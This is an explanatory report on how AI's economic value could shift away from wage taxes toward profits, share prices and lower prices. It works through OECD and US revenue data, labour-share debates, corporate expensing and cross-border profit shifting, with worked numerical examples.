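# Where Tax Revenue Comes From If AI's Value Escapes the Tax Base

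## What governments tax now, and four places AI's value can go

A tax is a compulsory payment to a government, and every tax applies to something, such as pay, profit, spending or land. The total amount it applies to is the tax base. For a tax on wages, the base is all the wages that employers in the country pay in a year. Revenue is roughly the base multiplied by the rate, so if the base shrinks, a government can collect less without cutting any rate.

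AI's value could escape the tax base because rich countries collect a very large share of their revenue from taxes on pay, and firms may come to use AI for work they now pay people to do. The value of that work would then go to some other person or company, which governments may tax more heavily than the worker, less heavily, or not at all.

### What rich countries tax

The 38 mostly rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected an average of 34.1 percent of GDP in tax in 2024, the highest average on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The United States collected 25.6 percent. The latest full breakdown by type of tax is for 2023 and covers all levels of government.

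| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (percent) | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Value-added tax | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| All other taxes | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Social security contributions are taxes, mostly on wages, that pay for state pensions and similar benefits; Americans call theirs payroll taxes. People owe personal income tax on dividends, rents, pensions and business income as well as on wages, so the total doesn't show how much comes from wages. The OECD (2025) split personal income tax revenue by source for 29 countries and found that employees' pay was the largest source in every one. On average, tax on employees' pay raised 6.0 percent of GDP, compared with 1.2 percent from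 pensions and benefits, 0.9 percent from self-employment and 0.5 percent from capital income such as dividends and interest.

Social security contributions add another 8.8 percent of GDP across the OECD. Taxes on pay therefore come to about 15 percent of GDP, or more than two fifths of all the tax these governments collect. The sum is rough because the two averages cover different sets of countries and the self-employed pay contributions too.

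The mix is changing slowly. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries, and in 17 of those the share from capital income rose. But recent growth in revenue has come from workers. When it announced the 2024 record, the OECD (2025) credited taxes on labour, whose effective rates governments had raised to meet spending pressures. An effective tax rate is the tax paid, after deductions and deferral, as a share of the income. Someone who earns $50,000 and pays $6,000 has an effective rate of 12 percent, whatever their tax bracket. Statisticians calculate a country's effective rate on labour by adding the income tax on wages to social security contributions and dividing by everything employers spend on their employees.

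### Why the United States leans on pay

A consumption tax is a tax on household spending, such as a 10 percent sales tax that adds $10 to a $100 pair of shoes. Most rich countries have a large national one, the value-added tax (VAT). Each business in a supply chain charges VAT on its sales and pays the government that amount minus the VAT it paid to its own suppliers. The United States has no VAT, so its column in the table shows a zero. American states and cities levy sales taxes, but the federal government has only excise taxes on selected goods, along with income, payroll, and estate and gift taxes.

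The US federal government gets most of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes. In fiscal 2024 they raised $2,426 billion and $1,709 billion, together 84 percent of total receipts of $4,918 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). The share was the same in fiscal 2025 and rose to 86 percent of $5.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. Corporate income tax supplied 7 percent that year and customs duties 3 percent. The Supreme Court voided many of the tariffs that had looked like a promising new source of revenue. The government refunded $145 billion during the year and kept about $173 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

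The 84 percent figure includes some tax on business and investment income. Price and Suresh (2026) therefore go slightly too far in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research institute RAND, when they describe both taxes as coming from labour income. About a fifth of individual income tax comes from business and investment income, according to the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy*. They put labour's part of federal revenue at about three quarters, counting tax on retirement income as well as on wages.

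The United States is not alone in relying heavily on personal income tax and social security contributions. Counting every level of government, they supplied 63.5 percent of American revenue in 2023, compared with 64.8 percent in Germany and an OECD average of 49.2 percent. But Germany also raises 18.5 percent of its revenue from a VAT, and the American federal government has no comparable tax to fall back on.

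The key figure for all these countries is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. If a country's income is $100 billion and its workers earn $60 billion, the labour share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent is the capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, buildings, loans and land. When the labour share falls, income moves from a base that governments tax heavily to one that most of them tax more lightly.

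### Following $100,000

Suppose an employer in the United States spends $100,000 a year on one job, and an AI system takes over that job. For simplicity, assume the system costs almost nothing to run.

Before the change, the $100,000 covered a salary of about $92,900 and the employer's half of the payroll tax. The two halves of that tax together take 15.3 percent of most pay, or about $14,200 here. Under the 2026 rules, a single worker with no other income would also owe about $11,600 in federal income tax. The Treasury would collect about $25,800 in all, or 26 percent of the $100,000. The employer owed no corporate tax on the $100,000 because companies deduct what they pay their staff.

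Now the employer has $100,000 to spare. It can go to four places.

**Other workers' pay.** The employer might raise the pay of the people who supervise the system, or of staff whose skills have become scarcer. If they are in the 22 percent income tax bracket, as many middle-income professionals are, the Treasury collects about $34,600. This is more than it lost, because the workers' existing pay has already used up the tax-free allowance and the lowest brackets. At the top federal rate of 37 percent, $100,000 of extra pay yields $37,000 in income tax alone. If the employer instead hires one new person at the old salary, the Treasury collects $25,800, as it did before.

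**The employer's profit.** The employer no longer has a salary to deduct, so its taxable profit rises by $100,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it owes $21,000 on that profit. This is $4,800 less than the tax the old job brought in, and much less than the same money would yield in tax if it were paid as raises.

That profit may be taxed again. If the company pays out the remaining $79,000 as dividends, shareholders in the top bracket owe up to 23.8 percent, or another $18,800. The total tax on the profit would then be almost $40,000, as much as on high pay. This second tax counts against the claim that the law taxes capital lightly, but it often never comes due, because companies can keep their profits and many shares sit in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that the law shields from tax. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* makes both points and lists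 the top rates on pay, profits and gains used here. Price and Suresh estimate that the corporate rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour.

**A higher share price.** Suppose the company spends the $100,000 on new equipment and deducts the whole cost at once, so its taxable profit does not change. Investors expect the equipment to pay off, and the company's shares become worth $100,000 more. The United States taxes a gain only when the owner sells, so shareholders owe nothing on the increase until then, and nothing at all if they never sell. Top-bracket shareholders who sell after holding their shares for more than a year owe 23.8 percent of the gain, or $23,800 on the full $100,000.

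**Lower prices.** Competition may force the employer to pass the whole saving on to its customers. Its profit then stays the same, nobody's pay goes up, and the federal government collects no tax on the $100,000. The customers still gain what economists call consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $50 for a service and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. A VAT would not tax this gain either. A customer who pays less for something pays less VAT on it, and their total VAT stays the same only if they spend the savings on something else the tax covers.

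| Where the $100,000 goes | First-round federal tax |
|---|---|
| The original job | $25,800 |
| Raises for other workers | $34,600 in the 22 percent bracket; $37,000 in income tax alone at the top rate |
| The employer's profit | $21,000 |
| A higher share price | Nothing until sale, then up to $23,800 |
| Lower prices | Nothing |

These figures cover only the first round, before anyone spends the money again. Customers with an extra $100,000 will spend most of it, and some of that will become another worker's taxable wage. Later rounds of spending narrow the differences between the rows, but they follow every outcome in the table, including the one in which nobody loses a job.

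### What the headline rates leave out

Governments can collect much less tax than headline rates suggest, and the corporate tax is the clearest example. Federal corporate tax receipts fell from $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to $381 billion in fiscal 2026, while the rate stayed at 21 percent. Part of the fall occurred because fiscal 2024 receipts included about $35 billion in 2023 payments that the tax authorities had let some companies postpone. Much of the rest resulted from a 2025 tax law that let companies take larger deductions for investment. American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) attributes a 24 percent drop in the first ten months of fiscal 2026 to that law. Companies that build data centres and buy AI hardware are among those with the most investment to deduct.

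The cost of the AI system also matters, unless it is trivial. If the employer pays an AI company $60,000 a year to do the work, only $40,000 of the $100,000 saving is left to divide. The $60,000 is a deductible cost for the employer and revenue for the AI company, where it again becomes pay, profit, a higher share price or, if rivals undercut the AI company, lower prices. If that company is in another country, much of the tax is paid there. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, treats this as a serious problem for most OECD countries, because so few of them host the leading AI developers. The United States hosts them, but multinationals can still move profits abroad on paper.

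Economists use the term tax incidence for who ends up worse off because of a tax, which can differ from who sends the payment. An employer sends half the payroll tax to the government, for example, but if it offers lower salaries to make up for the cost, the workers bear that half too. Similarly, shareholders may bear the $21,000 of corporate tax in the example through lower returns, workers through lower pay, or customers through higher prices, and economists have argued about the proportions for decades. The table records payments, which a finance ministry needs to forecast revenue, but it doesn't show who bears the tax.

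Finally, profit can be divided into normal return and economic rent. The normal return is what an investment must earn, given its risk, for anyone to make it, and rent is anything above that. If equally risky shares pay 7 percent, a data centre has to promise about 7 percent to find investors. If it earns 12 percent because its owner has a model that no rival can match, 5 points of that are rent. A tax that falls only on rent should not, in theory, put anyone off investing, whereas a tax on the normal return may mean that nobody builds the data centre. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents in an AI economy to come from unimproved land, rights to radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly power in AI itself. They add that telling rent from normal returns is difficult in practice.

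### Which way the money goes

Nobody knows how AI's value will divide among pay, profits, share prices and lower prices. It depends partly on whether displaced workers soon find jobs at similar pay. If they do, most of the value stays in pay, which governments already tax best, although Price and Suresh reckon that even then the shock to the federal budget would be equivalent to a recession. The loss of revenue also depends on which jobs disappear. Income tax rates rise with earnings, so losing one $400,000 job costs the Treasury more than losing four at $100,000, and current AI systems are good at highly paid office work.

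Competition among AI suppliers matters as much. If a few companies control the best systems and charge high prices, most of the wages that firms save will become profit, and much of that profit will be reflected in share prices. If many suppliers sell similar systems at close to the cost of running them, the savings will go to customers. Price and Suresh warn that prices could then fall so widely that federal revenue drops even while the economy produces as much as before.

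ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that AI will not shrink labour's share of income or destroy the tax base, and that moving taxes from labour to capital in anticipation could slow the adoption of AI. Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, think a shrinking labour share is likely enough to start preparing for. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, with a simultaneous shift of income towards capital limiting the gain.

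For a finance ministry, the dispute is mainly about which of the four places will receive most of the value and how much tax the ministry can collect there.

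## Wages: whether work will still carry the tax system

If most of AI's value ended up in pay, rich countries could leave their tax systems much as they are. The argument that it will end up elsewhere has four premises:

1. AI can do more and more tasks for less than it costs to employ a person.
2. The people who lose their jobs do not find other work at similar pay.
3. The income they lose goes to the owners of companies and machines, so the labour share falls.
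4. Governments tax those owners more lightly than they taxed the workers.

The argument needs all four.

### Cheaper machines and the next job

Few economists doubt that AI is becoming cheaper than people at some tasks, but its effect on the wider economy is less clear. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) call the economic impact disappointing so far outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing. They suspect firms need time to adopt AI and reorganise around it, and think a much larger change may come soon.

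Even a machine that outperforms people at every task need not put them out of work, because it may be more valuable doing something else. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an AI chip can handle 30 customer calls an hour and a person can handle 20. If chips are scarce and law firms will pay $60 an hour to use them, each call handled by a chip costs $2. An employer would then pay a person up to $40 an hour to answer calls, even though the chip is faster.

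Now suppose chipmakers produce so many chips that the price of using one drops to $3 an hour. A call then costs 10 cents, and an hour of the person's work is worth $2. The person is as good at the job as before but can't live on the pay. Comparative advantage means there is always something a person can usefully do, but it doesn't limit how far wages can fall, and governments rely on wages for tax revenue.

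New kinds of work could keep wages up. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* relies on the precedent of workers displaced by industrial machinery, computers and the internet, who often moved into new occupations, including some the technology had created.

Even so, many of the displaced workers did badly. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reviews studies of people who lost their jobs and reports that their earnings often stayed lower for years. In one of these studies, Braxton and Taska attribute nearly half of the average loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills for the new jobs in their own occupation take worse-paid jobs in another. Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches. Ten years later, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations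 or to have stopped working.

For tax revenue, though, the total amount of pay matters more than who earns it. Dynan and colleagues also cite research by Autor and co-authors on the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally recovered in full, almost entirely because new people took jobs, while few of the workers who had lost jobs found new ones. So the number of people paying tax on wages can recover even if the original workers never do, though that number doesn't show whether the new jobs paid as well as the old ones.

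### How small labour's share could become

The American labour share stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though machines took over a great deal of work. This is hard to explain with the simplest models of automation, in which every task that passes to a machine adds to the capital share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses an idea from the economist William Baumol to explain the stability. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, grow as a share.

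Suppose a country spends $50 on things that machines make and $50 on things that people do, and the machine-made things become ten times cheaper. If customers buy twice as many of them, spending on them falls to $10. Human work still receives $50, so the labour share rises from 50 to 83 percent. If customers buy twenty times as many, spending on them rises to $100 and the labour share falls to 33 percent.

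Food is an example of the first case. People eat only so much, so as food gets cheaper, they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If the rest of the economy is like food, near-complete automation could leave a few essential human tasks that take most of people's spending, because everything else would cost so little. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

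In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this at least for the United States. An extra machine was of little use without an extra worker to run it, so capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 percent. But they expect AI and robots eventually to do every necessary task, including building and running more robots. An extra machine would then need no worker, and capital's share would approach 100 percent.

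Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise as long as some important goods still need people, so they disagree with Aghion, Jones and Jones mostly about whether any such goods will remain. That depends on what machines will be able to do and on whether customers will still pay for a human nurse or musician when a machine is as good.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks Trammell and Patel jump too quickly to the extreme case. He finds it plausible that the capital share will rise, but argues that it would reach 100 percent only if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital kept growing faster than labour income forever. Capital could keep doing that only if the return on new machines always covered their wear plus the 3 to 5 percent or so that savers want in return for waiting. Rapid progress makes this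 harder because it makes last year's chips obsolete, and machines that lose their value quickly have to earn more to be worth buying. Albrecht describes a middle course in which the capital share climbs to 50, 60 or 70 percent and stops.

Even in the middle scenario, where the capital share rises from 35 to 70 percent of output, the base for taxes on pay would shrink by more than half, from 65 to 30 percent.

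Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that in a competitive economy automation can raise wages while it lowers the labour share, up to a point that depends on how much capital there is per worker. If output doubles while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent, total pay rises by a third, and so does revenue from a flat tax on pay, though that revenue falls as a share of the economy.

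### The labour share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the American labour share, meaning pay and benefits as a share of the output of businesses outside farming, at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. As a share of all domestic income, a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

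It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, partly blames AI adoption. But Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, found that in 2022, before most firms had tried generative AI, the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. GDN Online attributes the longer decline to weaker unions and globalisation. The fall has since sped up. The official share fell by one point between the first and third quarters of 2026, compared with an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, although two quarters are a short period to judge by.

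National figures also can't show what would have happened without AI. Comparing regions gets closer to an answer. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, which found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions.

Pay has grown, but more slowly than output. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay did worse in the second quarter, when real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site. In the third quarter, businesses raised output at an annual rate of 4.9 percent without any increase in hours worked. So the labour share is falling mainly because output is growing without more work, and the wage base is still growing in dollars.

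There is less evidence about white-collar hiring. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation paper, Muresianu accepts that the market for entry-level office jobs has slowed but thinks the case that AI is the main cause is weak. He cites Yale Budget Lab analysis finding that changes in the labour force so far resemble those that followed earlier technologies such as the personal computer. He also cites an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent and the 83.7 percent of prime-age adults who were working or looking for work. These figures are reassuring about the labour market as a whole, but graduates are a small part of it, so a freeze in hiring them might not show up.

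Other sceptics doubt that income is shifting from labour to capital at all. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, prefers to measure labour's share of net income, which leaves out taxes and depreciation (the value that equipment loses each year). On that measure, the American labour share is close to its long-run average of 69 percent.

The two measures can both be right. Suppose that of every $100 of output, $60 goes to workers, $10 covers depreciation of equipment and $30 goes to owners. Companies then rely more on computers that wear out quickly, and the split becomes $56, $16 and $28. Labour's share of total output has fallen by four percentage points, but its share of net income is still two thirds, so owners haven't gained at workers' expense. However, the Treasury cannot tax depreciation, so the income it can tax has dropped from $90 to $84 of every $100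 produced.

### Whether owners pay less

The economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate in the United States is about 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel argues that the lower figure mostly reflects timing. Companies can deduct the full cost of equipment at once, which delays their tax bills, but they can also deduct wages at once. He cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal rate on labour is 17 percent, and work by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that puts the average effective rate on investment between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. If he is right, a shift of income from workers to owners could raise revenue.

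His comparison has two weaknesses. Much of the tax on investment is the second tax, on shareholders, which often never comes due. And 17 percent is an average over all workers, including low earners who pay little income tax, whereas AI may replace people who pay much more. But the tax gap between the job and the profit in the $100,000 example was only $4,800, much smaller than the gap Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo found. Of the four premises, this one depends most on the details of tax law, especially on what companies can deduct.

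### The most that taxes on pay could raise

If the labour share falls a long way, governments could try to make up the lost revenue by raising tax rates on pay. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the limit of that approach.

If capital's share of output is *a*, workers receive 1 − *a*, and a tax on pay at rate *t* raises revenue equal to *t*(1 − *a*) of output. The government can't push *t* close to 100 percent without losing revenue, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of labour supply, *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 0.5 percent more.

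The derivation has four steps:

1. The amount of work people do is proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*.
2. Output falls by less than work does, because the machines and buildings are still there. In the model, output is proportional to work raised to the power 1 − *a*, and therefore to (1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)).
3. Revenue is the tax rate times workers' share of output, so it is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)). Raising the rate increases the first factor and shrinks the second. The two effects balance when *t* = 1/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)), and revenue is then at its highest.
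4. Multiplying that rate by workers' share of output gives the ceiling: (1 − *a*)/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

With *e* at 0.5, the formula gives these results. The last column compares output with what it would be with no tax on pay.

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Ceiling on revenue, share of output | Output lost because of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 75 percent | 49 percent | 37 percent |
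| 70 percent | 87 percent | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| 95 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent |

No government would want to be at these ceilings. In the first row, the tax takes three quarters of every dollar earned, people do half as much work, and the 49 percent is a share of a much smaller economy.

A more useful test is whether taxes on pay could still raise as much as they do today, which is about 15 percent of GDP in rich countries. If 35 percent of GDP goes to capital and the rest to pay, an average tax rate of 23 percent on all pay would raise that much. If capital's share is 70 percent, the rate would have to be 50 percent. At 95 percent, no rate would be high enough.

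The model also holds the capital stock fixed, but investors would probably build fewer offices and machines if people worked less. If capital shrank in step with work, the ceiling would be (1 − *a*)/(1 + *e*), or 43, 20 and 3 percent in the three cases.

These are all shares of output, and Korinek and Lockwood note that AI that cut the labour share so far would probably also make the economy much bigger. If output quadrupled while the labour share fell from 65 to 30 percent, total pay would rise by 85 percent. A government could then pay for everything it buys now without raising tax rates. Korinek and Lockwood still expect governments to want other revenue sources, because workers would fall so far behind owners.

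### Which jobs disappear

The table compares three ways American workers could lose the same $400,000 in salaries, using the 2026 tax rules for single people with no other income.

| Jobs lost | Income tax | Payroll tax | Total federal tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at $400,000 | $103,100 | $36,300 | $139,400 |
| Four at $100,000 | $52,700 | $61,200 | $113,900 |
| Eight at $50,000 | $30,600 | $61,200 | $91,800 |

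Someone who earns $50,000 pays no income tax on the first $16,100 and at most 12 percent on the rest. Most of a $400,000 salary is taxed at 24 percent or more. Losing one job at $400,000 would reduce income tax revenue as much as losing 27 jobs at $50,000, with $1.35 million in total pay.

Payroll tax, by contrast, takes a smaller share of high pay, because its 12.4 percent Social Security portion stops at $184,500 of pay in 2026. Counting income and payroll tax together, the $400,000 job brings in about as much federal revenue as twelve jobs at $50,000. The differences across all households are smaller but still large. The top fifth paid an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, according to the Congressional Budget Office figures that Dynan and colleagues use.

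It is not yet clear which workers AI will affect most. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre, which found that people in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be better placed than others to change jobs. Millions would still struggle to do so, many of them in clerical and administrative work. If clerical workers bear most of the losses, the payroll taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare will lose the most revenue. If lawyers and software engineers do, income tax will lose the most, unless those who keep such jobs, some of them paid partly in company stock, earn enough more to make up the difference.

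## Corporate profits: deductions at home and profits moved abroad

In the $100,000 example, an employer that replaced a worker with AI owed $21,000 in corporate tax on its higher profit. That assumes the employer has a taxable profit in the country where the job was. A company can report large profits to its shareholders and still owe little tax, either because the law lets it deduct costs early or because the profit belongs, on paper, to an affiliate (another company in the same group) in a low-tax country. Early deductions mostly delay tax, while moving profit abroad usually reduces it permanently.

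### Growing without a taxable profit

Under expensing, a company deducts the whole cost of new equipment from its taxable profit at once, as it does with wages. In its accounts, it spreads the cost over the years it expects the equipment to last. If it buys servers for $100 million and expects them to last five years, it records a cost of $20 million a year.

The 2025 US tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made expensing permanent for equipment, including the chips and servers in data centres. It also restored expensing for research done in the United States. Since 2022, companies had had to spread those deductions over several years. York estimates in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA* that over ten years the equipment rule will cost the Treasury $473 billion and the research rule $178 billion.

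Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of services in its first year, spends $4 billion on staff, power and other running costs, and spends the remaining $6 billion on chips. Sales grow by half in the second year, and it again spends all its spare cash on chips. Then growth stops, and it spends $3 billion a year on new chips. The company spreads the cost of each chip over five years in its accounts but deducts the full cost at once on its tax return.

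| Year (billions of dollars) | Sales | Running costs | New chips | Profit in the accounts | Taxable profit | Tax at 21 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 | 1.3 |

In the first two years the company reports $10.8 billion in profit to its shareholders and owes no tax. If it had kept growing and reinvesting, it would still owe nothing. Once growth stops, it has already used up the deductions for its older chips, so its taxable profit is higher than its reported profit. In year 5 its tax is 30 percent of reported profit. Some tax is still postponed even then, because the company keeps buying new chips and deducting them early.

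Companies can also deduct interest on the money they borrow to build data centres. US law caps the deduction for net interest at 30 percent of earnings, and since 2025 companies have again measured those earnings before subtracting depreciation. For a company with $10 billion in earnings before depreciation and $6 billion in depreciation, the change raises the cap from $1.2 billion to $3 billion.

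Expensing and interest deductions together can turn the corporate tax into a subsidy. Say a company borrows $100 million at 6 percent to buy chips, and deducting their full cost immediately saves it $21 million in tax. Over the next year the chips bring in $106 million, just enough to repay the loan with interest, and wear out. The company deducts the $6 million of interest and pays 21 percent tax on the remaining $100 million, or $21 million. It breaks even on the chips but has had $21 million from the Treasury interest-free for a year. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service finds that the tax system subsidises many corporate investments financed with debt.

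Losses postpone tax too. An AI developer may for years spend far more on research and computing than it earns. US law lets it carry those losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable profit in a later year. If a developer has accumulated $20 billion of losses and then earns $10 billion a year, it pays tax on only $2 billion in each of the first two years. It owes $420 million a year, or 4.2 percent of its profit. In the third year it uses up its losses and owes about $1.3 billion. This is hardly a giveaway, since the losses were real costs that the company had to wait to deduct. But a finance ministry shouldn't expect much corporate tax from AI developers in their first profitable years.

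### Tax postponed and tax never paid

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together reported US profits of $315 billion for 2025 and paid 4.9 percent of that in federal corporate tax, according to Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*. Tesla paid nothing. At the full 21 percent rate, the four companies would have paid $51 billion more. Gardner works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that wants large companies to pay more tax. A wider count by Gardner and Marasini, *At Least 88 Profitable U.S. Corporations Paid Zero Federal Income Tax*, found that the 88 companies had $105 billion of US income.

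One year's payments can't show whether a company has avoided tax or only postponed it. Amazon's accounts put its federal tax for 2025 at $12.4 billion, but only $1.2 billion was due for that year, and the company deferred the other $11.1 billion. In 2023 and 2024, when US companies still had to spread their research deductions over several years, Amazon owed much more each year than the tax expense in its accounts. Over the three years, $18.9 billion of the $20.4 billion total fell due, or about 93 percent.

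The postponement has continued into 2026, though. Amazon (2026) reported $12.8 billion of deferred tax worldwide for the first quarter, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. Some of that is probably tax on paper gains on its investments, which companies also record as deferred.

More of Meta's tax saving is permanent. ITEP calculates that Meta paid $13.7 billion less for 2025 than it would have at the full rate. The largest single reason was the early deduction of equipment, but $3.9 billion came from tax breaks for research and $4.3 billion from deductions for employees' stock options beyond the cost Meta had recorded in its accounts. Meta will not have to pay back either amount later, so about 60 percent of the gap is permanent. The Treasury recovers some of the money from Meta's employees, who generally owe income tax of up to 37 percent on the gain from their options.

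The United States has a minimum tax meant to limit such gaps. Since 2023, companies with average profits above $1 billion have had to pay at least 15 percent of the profit they report to shareholders, with adjustments. The tax reduced Meta's gain from the 2025 law by about $16 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*. Meta still expected to pay much less federal tax in cash. One adjustment lets companies subtract the faster tax depreciation on equipment, so a company that spends heavily on data centres can pay well below 15 percent of its reported profit.

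York, who works at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours expensing, expects the fall in corporate tax revenue to be mostly temporary, because companies claim the last deductions for old equipment along with the full cost of new equipment while the new rules take effect. She estimates that the equipment rule cost the Treasury $66.3 billion in its first year and will cost $21.5 billion in its tenth. In 2035, each percentage point of the corporate rate would raise almost as much as it would have without the law. That projection includes tax on the extra growth she expects from the law, so the recovery will be weaker if the growth doesn't come.

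A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 helps show how much of the cost is a matter of timing. It would stop companies from expensing property used in AI data centres, except in buildings with a high environmental rating. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, also for the Tax Foundation, estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. Revenue would start at $6.9 billion a year and turn negative from 2034, as companies took the deductions the bill had delayed. But the estimate assumes that the data centre boom slows after 2030. If spending kept growing fast, the deductions delayed each year would exceed the earlier ones coming due, and the bill would raise money for longer.

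### Why it matters whether the profits are rent

Economists measure the tax on new investment with the marginal effective tax rate, the share of a break-even investment's return that goes to tax over its life. Dynan and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts this rate at about 6 percent for equipment over the coming decade and about 21 percent for business buildings after the next few years. According to CBO (2026), the 2025 law lowers the cost of investment mainly by letting firms expense equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the average rate on corporate assets from 12.5 to 7.0 percent.

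These rates are low because expensing makes the Treasury something like a partner in each investment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips and its investors require a 10 percent return. The deduction immediately saves the company $21 million in tax. If the chips bring in $110 million a year later, the company owes $23.1 million, which is the original $21 million plus 10 percent interest, so the Treasury breaks even. If the chips bring in $130 million, the company owes $27.3 million. The extra $4.2 million is 21 percent of the $20 million earned above the required return.

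Corporate tax with expensing therefore exempts the normal return and taxes economic rent in full. Dynan and colleagues put the combined tax on rents, and on income from assets that companies already own, at 28 percent, combining the 21 percent corporate rate with an effective rate of 9 percent on shareholders' gains. If AI generates large rents in the United States, expensing only delays the Treasury's revenue from them. If competition pushes AI companies' profits down to the normal return, the Treasury will collect very little from them, even in the long run.

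The purchases that cloud companies deduct are income for their suppliers. When a cloud company buys chips, the money goes to designers such as Nvidia in the United States, and from them to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. These suppliers owe corporate tax on their profits in the same years that their customers deduct the purchases. So a country that makes the hardware can collect tax during the investment boom, while a country that hosts only data centres has to wait until they make taxable profits.

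### How the profit from a model moves abroad

A multinational pays tax separately in each country where it has affiliates. The affiliates trade with one another, and the prices they charge determine which of them makes the profit. The law requires them to charge the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on, known as arm's-length prices. These are easy to check for a barrel of oil but not for the right to use an AI model that nobody else sells.

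Suppose an American company has developed a model that it wants to sell abroad.

1. Before anyone knows how successful the model will be, an affiliate in a country with a 5 percent corporate rate buys the rights to it outside the United States for $2 billion.
2. The model succeeds. Customers in a country with a 25 percent rate pay $10 billion a year to a local sales affiliate.
3. The sales affiliate spends $0.7 billion on staff and marketing and pays $9 billion in royalties to the affiliate that owns the rights. It deducts both, so its profit is $0.3 billion and its tax $75 million.
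4. The owner of the rights pays $3 billion for computing and keeps a profit of $6 billion. It owes $300 million in tax at 5 percent, ignoring any deduction for the price it paid for the rights.

The group pays $375 million in tax on $6.3 billion of profit. It would pay $1,575 million if it earned all of that profit where its customers live. The affiliate takes four months to earn back the $2 billion it paid for the rights.

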